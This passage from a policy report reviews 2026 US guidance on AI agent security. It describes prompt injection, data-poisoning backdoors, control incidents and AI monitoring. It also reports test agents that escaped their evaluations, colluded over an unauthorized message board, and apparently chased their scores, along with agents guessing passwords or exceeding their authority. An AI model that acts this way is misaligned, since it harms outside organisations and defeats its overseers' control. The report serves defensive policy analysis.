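Mallah wants reporting to be mandatory for systems above a certain capability or scale, because companies have good reasons to keep their failures quiet. Any such rule would first need to define a reportable incident clearly enough to settle whether the 445 deleted emails count. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA based their definition of a "control incident" on the operator's limits rather than the agent's access, but the only limit set by the user who lost those emails was an ambiguous sentence.

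## Requests to government and NIST's summary of the comments, March to June 2026

Most requests in the docket asked NIST to revise guidance it already had. Microsoft and Anthropic, for example, told NIST that its definition of an incident doesn't fit agents. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. They name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade groups and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its supporters.

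CAISI had partly prompted this answer by citing several NIST publications as background in the notice and asking, in one of its nine priority questions, which existing guidelines apply to agents. But the position also has practical merit, because companies already employ people who know these documents and auditors who check against them.

### The frameworks and the overlay proposal

The filers mostly had four publications in mind:

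- The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life.
- SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, from login rules to fire protection. Federal agencies must select from it for their own systems.
- The Cybersecurity Framework lists results that a security programme should achieve, such as detecting intrusions, and leaves the methods to each organisation.
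- SP 800-218A recommends practices for developing generative AI models securely.

NIST can adapt such a framework through a profile, which selects the parts that matter for one kind of system, or through an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance. NIST produces an overlay by tailoring a baseline, a standard selection from the SP 800-53 catalogue.

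NIST had started work on overlays for AI in 2025, before it issued the request, and its planned cases include the use of single agents and of several agents together. The filers who asked for agent overlays in March 2026 were therefore supporting an existing plan.

An overlay might, for example, change AU-3, the control on the content of audit records. AU-3 requires each record to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. If the bookkeeper's firm paid the printing company $480, an audit record of the payment would have to include these details.

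| AU-3 requires | If the bookkeeper pays | If her assistant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Payment of $480 | Payment of $480 |
| Time and place | 10:14, the bank's payment service | 10:14, the bank's payment service |
| Source | Her login at the office computer | A tool call by the payment agent, after the assistant read her mail |
| Outcome | Paid | Paid |
| Identities | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper, the assistant and the payment agent |

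NIST would not need to change the wording of AU-3. Its enhancement AU-3(1) requires organisations to record additional information and leaves a blank for them to specify what. An overlay for agents could fill the blank with the model's version, the person who delegated the task and the text the agent had read before it acted. An auditor who already checks AU-3 would then have a few more fields to look for.

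The "source" row is harder than it looks. If the assistant had forty emails in its input when it made the payment, the log can list all forty, but there is often no reliable way to tell which one led to the payment. An overlay can require a complete record, but that would not solve this problem.

*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) wrote for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes larger gaps. It points out that SP 800-53 assumes an organisation can attribute each action to a specific actor, which becomes very difficult once agents create other agents. If the assistant starts ten temporary sub-agents and deletes them an hour later, the log may name an agent whose instructions nobody kept.

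They also argue that NIST designed its frameworks for deterministic software, which only executes predefined instructions. This is overstated for SP 800-53, which also has controls for screening, training and supervising people, who aren't deterministic. The problem is more that an agent falls between the controls for people and those for software, because it has some of an employee's discretion but runs as a program. The criticism is stronger for SP 800-218A, which covers only the model and not how a company connects an agent to its tools or runs it afterwards.

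### Outcomes or engineering requirements?

FDD and the technology trade associations agreed that NIST should build on its existing work, but disagreed about how much of the result should be compulsory. Wallsten and Oh Lam list nine groups that asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance, including BSA, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and CCIA.

CCIA wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to industry. It argues that companies use agents in such different settings that a rule written for one may do harm in another, and that the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also thinks consumer protection law already covers some possible abuses, and that legislators should add laws only where they can demonstrate a gap. TechNet, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, asked for an iterative approach with "practical guidance, real-world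 testing, and alignment with existing risk management frameworks".

A rule that specifies an outcome lets firms choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require that an agent never pay an account its user hasn't approved. The bookkeeper's firm could comply with a fixed list of accounts, a prompt for each new account, or a design like CaMeL. A rule requiring a prompt for every payment would commit the firm to a method that several commenters thought people would soon ignore.

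But a required outcome is only useful if someone can check it. Testers can check fairly easily whether an agent makes payments to unapproved accounts, but they can't certify with the same confidence that it "resists hijacking". CCIA itself says methods for evaluating agents are in their infancy. Its comparison with aviation, where regulators have moved towards performance-based rules, also supports its opponents to some extent, because aircraft makers can choose their methods but still have to meet the rules.

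Siskind and colleagues want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements in two of its development standards, SP 800-160 and SP 800-218. The requirements would cover what an agent is authorized to do, how securely it calls tools, and how its operator contains it and controls changes to it. Federal agencies would then be allowed to buy only systems that comply.

They would also make "least agency" a formal purchasing standard. This principle, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs. It goes further than least privilege, which allows the bookkeeper's assistant access to the payment tool because it needs that tool. Under least agency, the bookkeeper would also ask whether the assistant needs to send payments itself or only prepare them for her.

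FDD asked NIST to work faster and issue interim guidance, partly because agencies were already deploying agents while NIST's overlays for them remained unfinished. Siskind and colleagues also believe that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory that works backwards from the outcomes an organisation cannot accept.

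At an agency that pays benefits, for instance, an unacceptable outcome might be an agent changing the bank details of 50,000 people overnight. Engineers would trace every route by which the agent could do that, then either remove the routes or use software the agent can't alter to cap the changes at, say, 20 a day. The cap works whether the cause is an attacker, a badly worded request or a faulty model. Siskind and colleagues accept that the method covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of, and would add monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

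Their evidence of the threat is mixed. The best comes from ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on "skills" for agents, where the security firm Koi found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, or nearly 8%. This shows that attackers were already targeting people who use agents. BRICKSTORM, their example of a Chinese state backdoor, was in ordinary business infrastructure rather than a model or agent, so it is better evidence of the attackers' skill than of the threat to AI systems.

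The two sides are closer than they sound. CCIA also wants the government to use its purchasing power to promote secure products, and FDD's requirements would directly bind only companies that sell to federal agencies. They disagree about whether a buyer should require particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Enough is probably known already to require limits on an agent's authority, since fixed rules in ordinary software are among the most mature controls available, but it would be premature to require a particular score on an injection test.

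### Stricter rules for developers than for users

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* on 19 May. The brief, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, proposes voluntary guidance from CAISI for organisations that use agents. For large AI developers, it proposes that Congress authorise minimum security standards.

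They give a different reason for each half. Organisations that use agents have very different needs. One that handles personal data might focus on restricting what its agents can read, while protections that suit an intelligence agency would be excessive for most businesses. Developers, however, can let in threats that their customers cannot detect. Crovitz and colleagues cite an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not appear to grow with the model's size. They also report that a single researcher put a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by altering text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training.

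In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it uses and to impose requirements on contractors. Crovitz and colleagues object that the Pentagon has no deadline and that the rules wouldn't cover any leading developer that doesn't sell to it. They want standards for all large developers within a few months of a new law. These would cover computer networks, data centres, staff, training data and audits of models before release.

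This is a sensible place to draw the line, but some of the proposed standards would be hard to meet. The brief describes the detection of poisoned models as an "open challenge", so a compulsory audit might produce certificates that give little assurance. Its case for checks on staff relies partly on the finding that more than 40% of top AI researchers at American companies and institutions took their first degree in China. That doesn't show that any of them works for Beijing. The brief's better evidence is the conviction of a Google engineer for passing AI technology to China.

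Crovitz and colleagues also note that a developer which spends heavily on controlling its own internal agents has less money to compete with rivals. To address this, they propose only that CAISI encourage higher standards. Encouragement seems unlikely to solve the problem, since each company would still gain by spending less than the others.

Their evidence that security fears delay adoption is partly circular, since for federal agencies they cite CAISI's own January announcement.

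### NIST AI 800-5

NIST's summary of the comments, NIST AI 800-5, is dated 18 May 2026, the day before the brief. Its authors are Jared Riggs, Maia Hamin, Neil Perry, Benjamin Edelman and Peter Cihon, who also worked on the agency's May workshop about AI incidents. In the abstract, they describe it as an overview of the responses on threats, ways to reduce and assess them, and the support government could offer.

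The abstract reports wide agreement on new threats, barriers to adoption and the need to adapt established security principles. It also lists three roles that commenters saw for government: offering implementation guidance, helping organisations share information, and promoting standards.

NIST could do all three without new powers. But the abstract lists them as examples from a longer list, so the absence of minimum requirements there doesn't mean NIST ignored FDD. The abstract is best read as a description of what people told NIST. It gives no number for "widely", mentions no disagreements and doesn't explain how the authors weighed a letter from an association with hundreds of members against one from an individual.

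Sharing information may be the hardest of the three roles, more for legal than technical reasons. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) told NIST that companies had been "grasping in the dark" since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Two developers that agree on how to secure their agents could worry that a regulator will treat them as a cartel. NIST doesn't enforce antitrust law, but CEI wants it to encourage the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Crovitz and colleagues, who cite CEI, want the two agencies to issue guidance to the same effect.

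FDD instead asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up the AI information-sharing centre that the White House had mentioned in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Members would report how an incident spread and what damage it did, as well as the technical traces an attacker left. For the false invoice, a member would report the chain of events from email to payment, which another firm could use even if the next attacker wrote a different email.

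Wallsten and Oh Lam's account of the comments, written for the Technology Policy Institute, was published on 2 June, two weeks after NIST's. The two accounts are consistent. Both find support for adapting existing guidance and record calls for shared information and common standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam link to each letter they discuss, so readers can check their account. They are sometimes imprecise about numbers, as when they attribute the case for extending NIST's frameworks to "almost everyone" but name six filers. Because both teams read the same letters, their agreement is good evidence of what the letters contained, but not of whether the letters were right.

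### How voluntary guidance can become binding

Wallsten and Oh Lam also argue on economic grounds that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect", because courts treat them as a measure of reasonable care, government buyers put them into contracts, and insurers use them to decide whom to cover. If that is right, the trade associations could get the voluntary guidance they argued for and still end up with obligations.

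The argument is strongest for purchasing. NIST wrote SP 800-171 as a set of recommended requirements for protecting sensitive government information outside federal systems. The Pentagon made it compulsory for contractors that hold such information by writing it into their contracts. FDD and the America First Policy Institute are asking for much the same thing for agents. Pillsbury had the same prospect in mind when it advised banks to take part early.

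Courts are a less certain route. A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what that means but usually isn't conclusive. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most of the industry had none either. A firm could similarly be found liable despite following every NIST recommendation, or could win despite ignoring one if it had a good alternative.

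Some legislatures have made the connection explicit. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's. CCIA's own letter also supports the connection to some extent, since it cites an FTC article to show that the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework fits with how the FTC enforces data security.

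Insurance has the weakest support, because Wallsten and Oh Lam give no example of an insurer that requires a NIST framework for agents. An insurer could ask the bookkeeper's firm whether it keeps a list of approved accounts and charge more if it doesn't. But an insurer with little data on losses from agents may prefer to exclude those losses from the policy, and then no standard would help the firm get cover for them.

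### Small developers and competition

A standard that companies have to follow in practice can also affect which of them can compete. ACT (the App Association), a trade association for small software developers, asked CAISI for guidance that scales with a company's size and that small developers can use directly. It warned that best practices could otherwise remain "aspirational artifacts for only the largest firms".

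The same testing takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Verifying a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial costs $1 and a developer repeats the test after each of twelve model updates a year, it spends $36,000 a year. That is 12% of revenue for a developer that earns $300,000 a year and 0.012% for one that earns $300 million.

NIST's early work on overlays gives ACT some reason to worry. In its January outline for an overlay on predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumed that the organisation had already put in place the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. A large bank or federal agency may well have done so, but a five-person company that sells an invoice assistant almost certainly hasn't, and would have to do so before the overlay was useful. NIST did invite suggestions for other starting points.

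A common standard can also help small developers. Without one, every large customer may send its own security questionnaire. If ten customers each require 40 hours of answers a year, the developer spends 400 hours on them, while a single recognised assessment might take a quarter of that. Free testing tools would reduce the work further. CCIA asked for open-source tools partly to help "smaller actors", and the America First Policy Institute suggested that CAISI supply some for organisations that can't build their own.

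Wallsten and Oh Lam say that ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. They don't consider that effect a major problem at present, because the filings came from companies at many levels of the market, including model developers, cloud platforms and sellers of identity and monitoring tools. In their view, no level is concentrated enough for one company to dictate the framework. But the variety of filers is a poor measure of concentration. Wallsten and Oh Lam give no market shares, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

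They are more concerned about NIST's choice of technical designs, especially for agent identity. If NIST builds its guidance around one company's system, every competitor has to work with it, and that company gains an advantage that may last for years. The same could happen with a certification scheme or a required enforcement layer.

NIST's identity project reduces this risk by favouring existing open standards such as OAuth, which any company can implement. Companies that already sell OAuth products would still have a head start, and a newcomer with a different design might have to support OAuth as well before a large customer would consider it. Guidance that specified outcomes would leave more room for the newcomer. A buyer could test whether the bank can tell which agent made a payment and on whose authority, and accept any design that passes. But the companies with the most staff to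 send to standards meetings would have the most influence over what the test required.

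## Incidents and new federal guidance, May to December 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide for organisations that want to use agents (CISA, 2026). It predates NIST's summary of the comments, which is dated 18 May. MeriTalk reports that the guide is meant for developers, vendors and operators, and that agents increasingly run in critical infrastructure and defence.

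CISA's announcement names three risks. Privilege escalation occurs when an agent, or someone controlling it, gains more access than the agent was granted. Emergent behaviour is behaviour nobody designed, which can appear when several components interact. An accountability gap exists when nobody can establish who was responsible for an action, as when the bookkeeper's assistant pays a bill with her password. The agencies recommend managing these risks within existing security frameworks, denying agents broad access (especially to sensitive data and critical systems), managing their identities carefully, and monitoring and assessing them regularly. The letters to CAISI had already covered most of this.

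The agencies' more distinctive advice is that, until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also recommend threat modelling, which is meant to prevent failures, so TinyFish, a company whose newsletter quotes this passage, goes a little too far in taking it to mean that firms should design for recovery and not for correctness. For the bookkeeper, the advice would support holding every payment until four o'clock. It is harder to follow at a power station, where an agent's mistake may damage a machine that no backup can restore.

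The May guide defines agentic AI differently than CAISI's January notice does. *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (McMurrough, Skeath and Ramirez, 2026) describes systems of one or more agents that rely on an AI model "to interpret and reason about the state of the world". The guide gives language models only as an example, whereas the notice requires a generative model. The guide could therefore cover a warehouse robot that has no generative model, which the notice leaves out.

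### Agents that left their test environments

Developers measure an agent's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network. The test does no harm as long as the agent can't reach anyone else's computers, but several agents did so in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. The report found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

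Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

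Google, Meta and other companies reported similar escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the developers' researchers thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands had happened over the summer. Nobody has counted that many, and the estimate mainly shows how little the researchers trusted their monitoring.

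These incidents belong to the third kind of risk in CAISI's notice, harm from a model that nobody has compromised. When the comments arrived in March, the evidence for this risk came mostly from experiments. By September, agents had entered the systems of real organisations without an attacker directing them there. The OpenAI case also looks a lot like specification gaming, CAISI's example, since the agents apparently prioritised the score over the exercise. The notice had not clearly covered the confidentiality of outsiders, such as the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

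The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary agents. The developers had set these agents a hacking task, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant has little reason to attack anyone. The number of incidents also doesn't show how common they are without the number of test runs, since four would be alarming in 1,000 runs but not many in a million.

Both sides of the dispute about threats could find support in the incidents. Apollo had singled out agents that AI companies use internally, and the escapes happened inside AI companies. Mallah had warned that no validated method existed for detecting harmful coordination among many agents, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents then took part in one attack. But the findings fall short of the scheming that Apollo and Mallah had warned about. The incidents also supported the companies that had emphasised access controls, because a closed network connection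 would have stopped Anthropic's models whatever they believed about their surroundings.

### Ten practices for developers

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, is particularly concerned about models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. Developers often test a model in this state to find out the most it can do, so the agent being tested may be more dangerous than the product later sold to customers.

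| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Containing and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

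The agencies link individual steps to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which a developer's security staff probably know already. Most commenters had wanted agents added to existing guidance in this way. Much of the preparation is also conventional: least privilege, a list of approved network destinations and a quick way to stop an agent.

The agencies also advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, the control that failed that summer when OpenAI's agents shared a message board. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently". That is a reasonable assumption after Anthropic's experience, and it means small mistakes matter more. A security team might once have left a minor gap in a test network for a week because no outsider could reach it, but an agent inside the network can look for gaps all day.

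The agencies also want developers to look for places where an agent could keep running, or leave something behind, after its operators think they have stopped it. They are especially concerned about an agent copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a copy could keep running elsewhere after the original is shut down. Where possible, they want developers to use infrastructure only once, so that nothing left on a test machine carries over to the next test.

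METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, they take about 1.7 million actions a day. A person who spends ten seconds on each action can check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 600 reviewers.

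Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI monitors. Experts told his publication that a combination of people, technical controls and AI systems works best. In practice, this probably means fixed rules block known dangers, an AI monitor flags perhaps a few hundred suspicious actions a day, and people review those. The weakness is that people won't see an action that both the rules and the monitor miss.

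Testing the controls can itself cause an incident. A developer may want to use an AI system to find security holes in a test environment before another agent does, but the system may escape through a hole it finds. The agencies therefore accept AI testers only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. They list testing critical systems as an area for future work.

The agencies also want developers to work with independent outside auditors. Johnson quotes critics who complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. A research group may understand better why an agent behaved as it did, while a response firm has more practice at tracing what an intruder accessed on a network, so a developer would want both after a break-in like the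 one at Hugging Face.

Finally, senior executives should be told about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. An engineer under pressure to finish an evaluation has a reason to restart it quickly. An executive may have the same reason, but having been told about the risks, will find it harder to claim ignorance of them later.

### What counts as a control incident

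The October definition of an agent system closely follows the one in the January notice but is slightly wider. It requires only that systems "typically" have a generative model and a scaffold, and it drops the notice's requirement that a system be able to make lasting changes outside itself. An agent that hid notes for later sessions in its own memory, against its operator's rules, could therefore cause an incident without changing anything else.

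In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions that an adversary directs count as instructed, and a footnote includes those caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The agencies therefore don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which, as NIST and federal law define it, a system or information is the target. One event can be both, and some of the report's earlier examples show where the boundary lies.

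| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward the bank's messages | No, an attacker gave the instruction | Yes |
| A backdoor makes a model approve a very large payment | No, someone planted the instruction | Yes |
| An agent guesses a password to get market figures its user wanted | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant buys software that nobody asked for | Yes, if the purchase is significant | Only if it breaks a law or a company policy |
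| An agent misreads an ambiguous request and deletes 445 emails | Doubtful, since the user did ask for a deletion | Doubtful |

The third and fourth rows are the definition's main achievement because they give the agencies a name for many of the cases behind Microsoft's and Anthropic's complaint about the older definitions. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and agents that move machinery without permission.

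Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify than they appear. If the task covered only a simulated network, a model that entered a real company's systems broke an implicit limit, and the event was a control incident. But if a test setup error had given the agent a real company's address as its target, the agent would have done exactly what its operator told it to do. The event would then arguably fall outside the definition, although the damage to the company would be the same. The agencies mention agents that exploit a "misconfiguration introduced by human error", so they probably wanted to include most cases of this kind.

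A definition based on the cause of an action is also hard to apply early in an investigation, because investigators often learn the cause last. A developer would do best to preserve the evidence and contain the agent first, and classify the incident later.

The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list a scoring system among the areas for future work. Until they have one, a developer that reports twenty incidents may simply have a lower threshold than one that reports two. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen. An example might be an agent that found an open connection to the internet and did not use it. A near-miss lets a developer fix a fault before it harms anyone, but only if somebody notices that luck prevented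 an incident.

Four days after the document appeared, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely in a press release, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". The bookkeeper never intended her assistant to forward the bank's messages, so the hidden text in the email would cause a control incident by this description. The joint document excludes that case. Under the press release's wording, the 445 deleted emails would also count, but an agent that broke its operator's rules without any effect outside the laboratory might not. A company that reads only the press release could report a different set of events from one that reads the document, so the longer definition is the one to use.

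### The victims

On 3 December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask developers to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and the last stage includes coordinating with those parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

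However, a victim can use a reporting channel only if it knows whom to contact. If a test agent entered the printing company's server, the company's log would show a strange login from a rented computer. The log might not show that the visitor was an AI agent or which developer was testing it, and few agents identified themselves to websites even in normal use. The company would probably blame a criminal and change its passwords.

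The developer, by contrast, may have a complete record of what the agent read, changed and left behind. This is the information the printing company needs most, and the company will learn it only if the developer detects the escape and decides to make contact. If thousands of escapes were possible, as the researchers thought, many victims might never hear about theirs.

Parnes's objection is therefore a fair criticism of relying on voluntary practices. The agencies wrote mainly for the organisations that run the agents, and they included no separate checklist for a company that an agent has broken into. Voluntary guidance also can't make a developer pay for the repairs. But following the advice to limit network access would protect potential victims better than any notice after an incident, because an agent that can't leave its test environment can't break into systems outside it.

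### A taxonomy of attacks on agents

The October document sets hijacking and backdoors aside, and the draft that NIST released on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December, deals with them. It is the new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, SP 2400-102, which continues the earlier AI 100-2 series. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Hamin and four co-authors classify attacks by the type of machine learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Two attacks from earlier examples would look roughly like this under the main headings:

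| | Hidden text in an invoice | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The agent is in use | The developer is training the model |
| Goal | A payment or a leak | Hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| Capability needed | Sending an email | Altering some of the data the developer will collect |
| Knowledge needed | Perhaps only that the firm uses an assistant | Where the developer gets its data |

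This classification helps a defender see which attacks she can do something about. The bookkeeper has some control over the attack in the first column but depends mostly on the developer to address the second.

According to NIST, the draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents. Readers can use it to find and cite specific entries. If two companies record the same kind of hijack under the same entry, others can add up their figures, which is difficult while each company uses its own terms. The index would also be a useful basis for the shared database of AI vulnerabilities that Lockheed Martin and others had requested, although the taxonomy describes types of attack and the database would have to record individual flaws in individual products.

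The two autumn documents largely split the notice's three categories. The taxonomy covers hostile inputs and tampered models, and the October practices cover uncompromised agents. Neither fully addresses what a firm should do in the hours after a hijack. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, applies but was not written for agents. In its bulletin of 2 November, NIST listed an update of that guide among its future tasks, along with better evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. These tasks came out of the May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended.

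### How much came from the January request?

NIST's summary of the comments obviously exists because of the request. For the later documents, the connection is much less certain.

| Document | Basis its publishers give | Connection with the request |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guide to adopting agents, 1 May | New risks from autonomous, connected systems | None in CISA's announcement, which doesn't list NIST as a partner |
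| Practices for control incidents, 16 October | Incidents in training and evaluation | CAISI, under its new name, is a co-author and reused its definition of an agent system |
| Report on the May incident workshop, 2 November | The White House's AI Action Plan | Cihon worked on both the workshop and the summary of comments |
| Draft taxonomy of attacks, 9 November | Published research, talks with experts, NIST's own work | Hamin worked on both the draft and the summary of comments |

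CISA's guide came out 53 days after comments closed. Six agencies in five countries had to agree on its text, so they had probably written much of it before the last comments arrived. Its advice on least privilege and existing frameworks matches what most commenters wanted, but security specialists have recommended both for decades, so the agencies could have included them without reading the comments.

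The October practices have the closest link in wording, but that link is to the notice, which CAISI wrote before anyone had commented on it. The shared definition shows that CAISI kept using its own language, and is no evidence that the letters changed anything.

The work on incidents also has a good explanation other than the request. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, six months before the request, had already told NIST and CAISI to work with industry so that standards and response frameworks would cover AI. Raunak and Cihon quoted the plan in their workshop slides. The escapes in the summer of 2026 then gave the agencies a pressing reason to finish some guidance. The introduction and definitions in the October document refer to incidents and to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, but not to the request.

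The comments are most likely to have influenced the footnote that compares a control incident with NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident. The footnote addresses a gap that Microsoft and Anthropic had described in their comments, which the center's staff had read. This does not prove influence, because NIST asked at its May workshop whether its incident guidance was sufficient, and other people may have pointed out the same gap there.

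The letters could also plausibly have influenced the taxonomy through shared authors. Hamin helped to summarise the letters, many of which discuss hijacking in detail, before the publication of the draft taxonomy, which lists her as an author. But the taxonomy would almost certainly have covered hijacking anyway, because it is the latest edition of a series that began before the request, and hijacking was the best-known attack on agents by 2026.

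Some federal advice concerns attacks carried out with agents. On 30 November, CISA warned that attackers were using agent software to reach more targets faster, with much the same techniques as before. The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step programme to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) covers both. The January notice had excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so neither is a response to it, except where the target is itself an agent.

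NIST's control overlays for agents, which many commenters had wanted, were still unfinished when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complained about them in March. NIST's two November bulletins on agents give no release date for the overlays. The bulletin on the taxonomy mentions only "future practice guides" that may draw on its terms. Since NIST had already planned the overlays in 2025, their publication alone would not show that the request had any effect. It would be clearer evidence if the overlays included a specific control that first appeared in a comment letter, such as a limit on an agent's cumulative risk over a long task.
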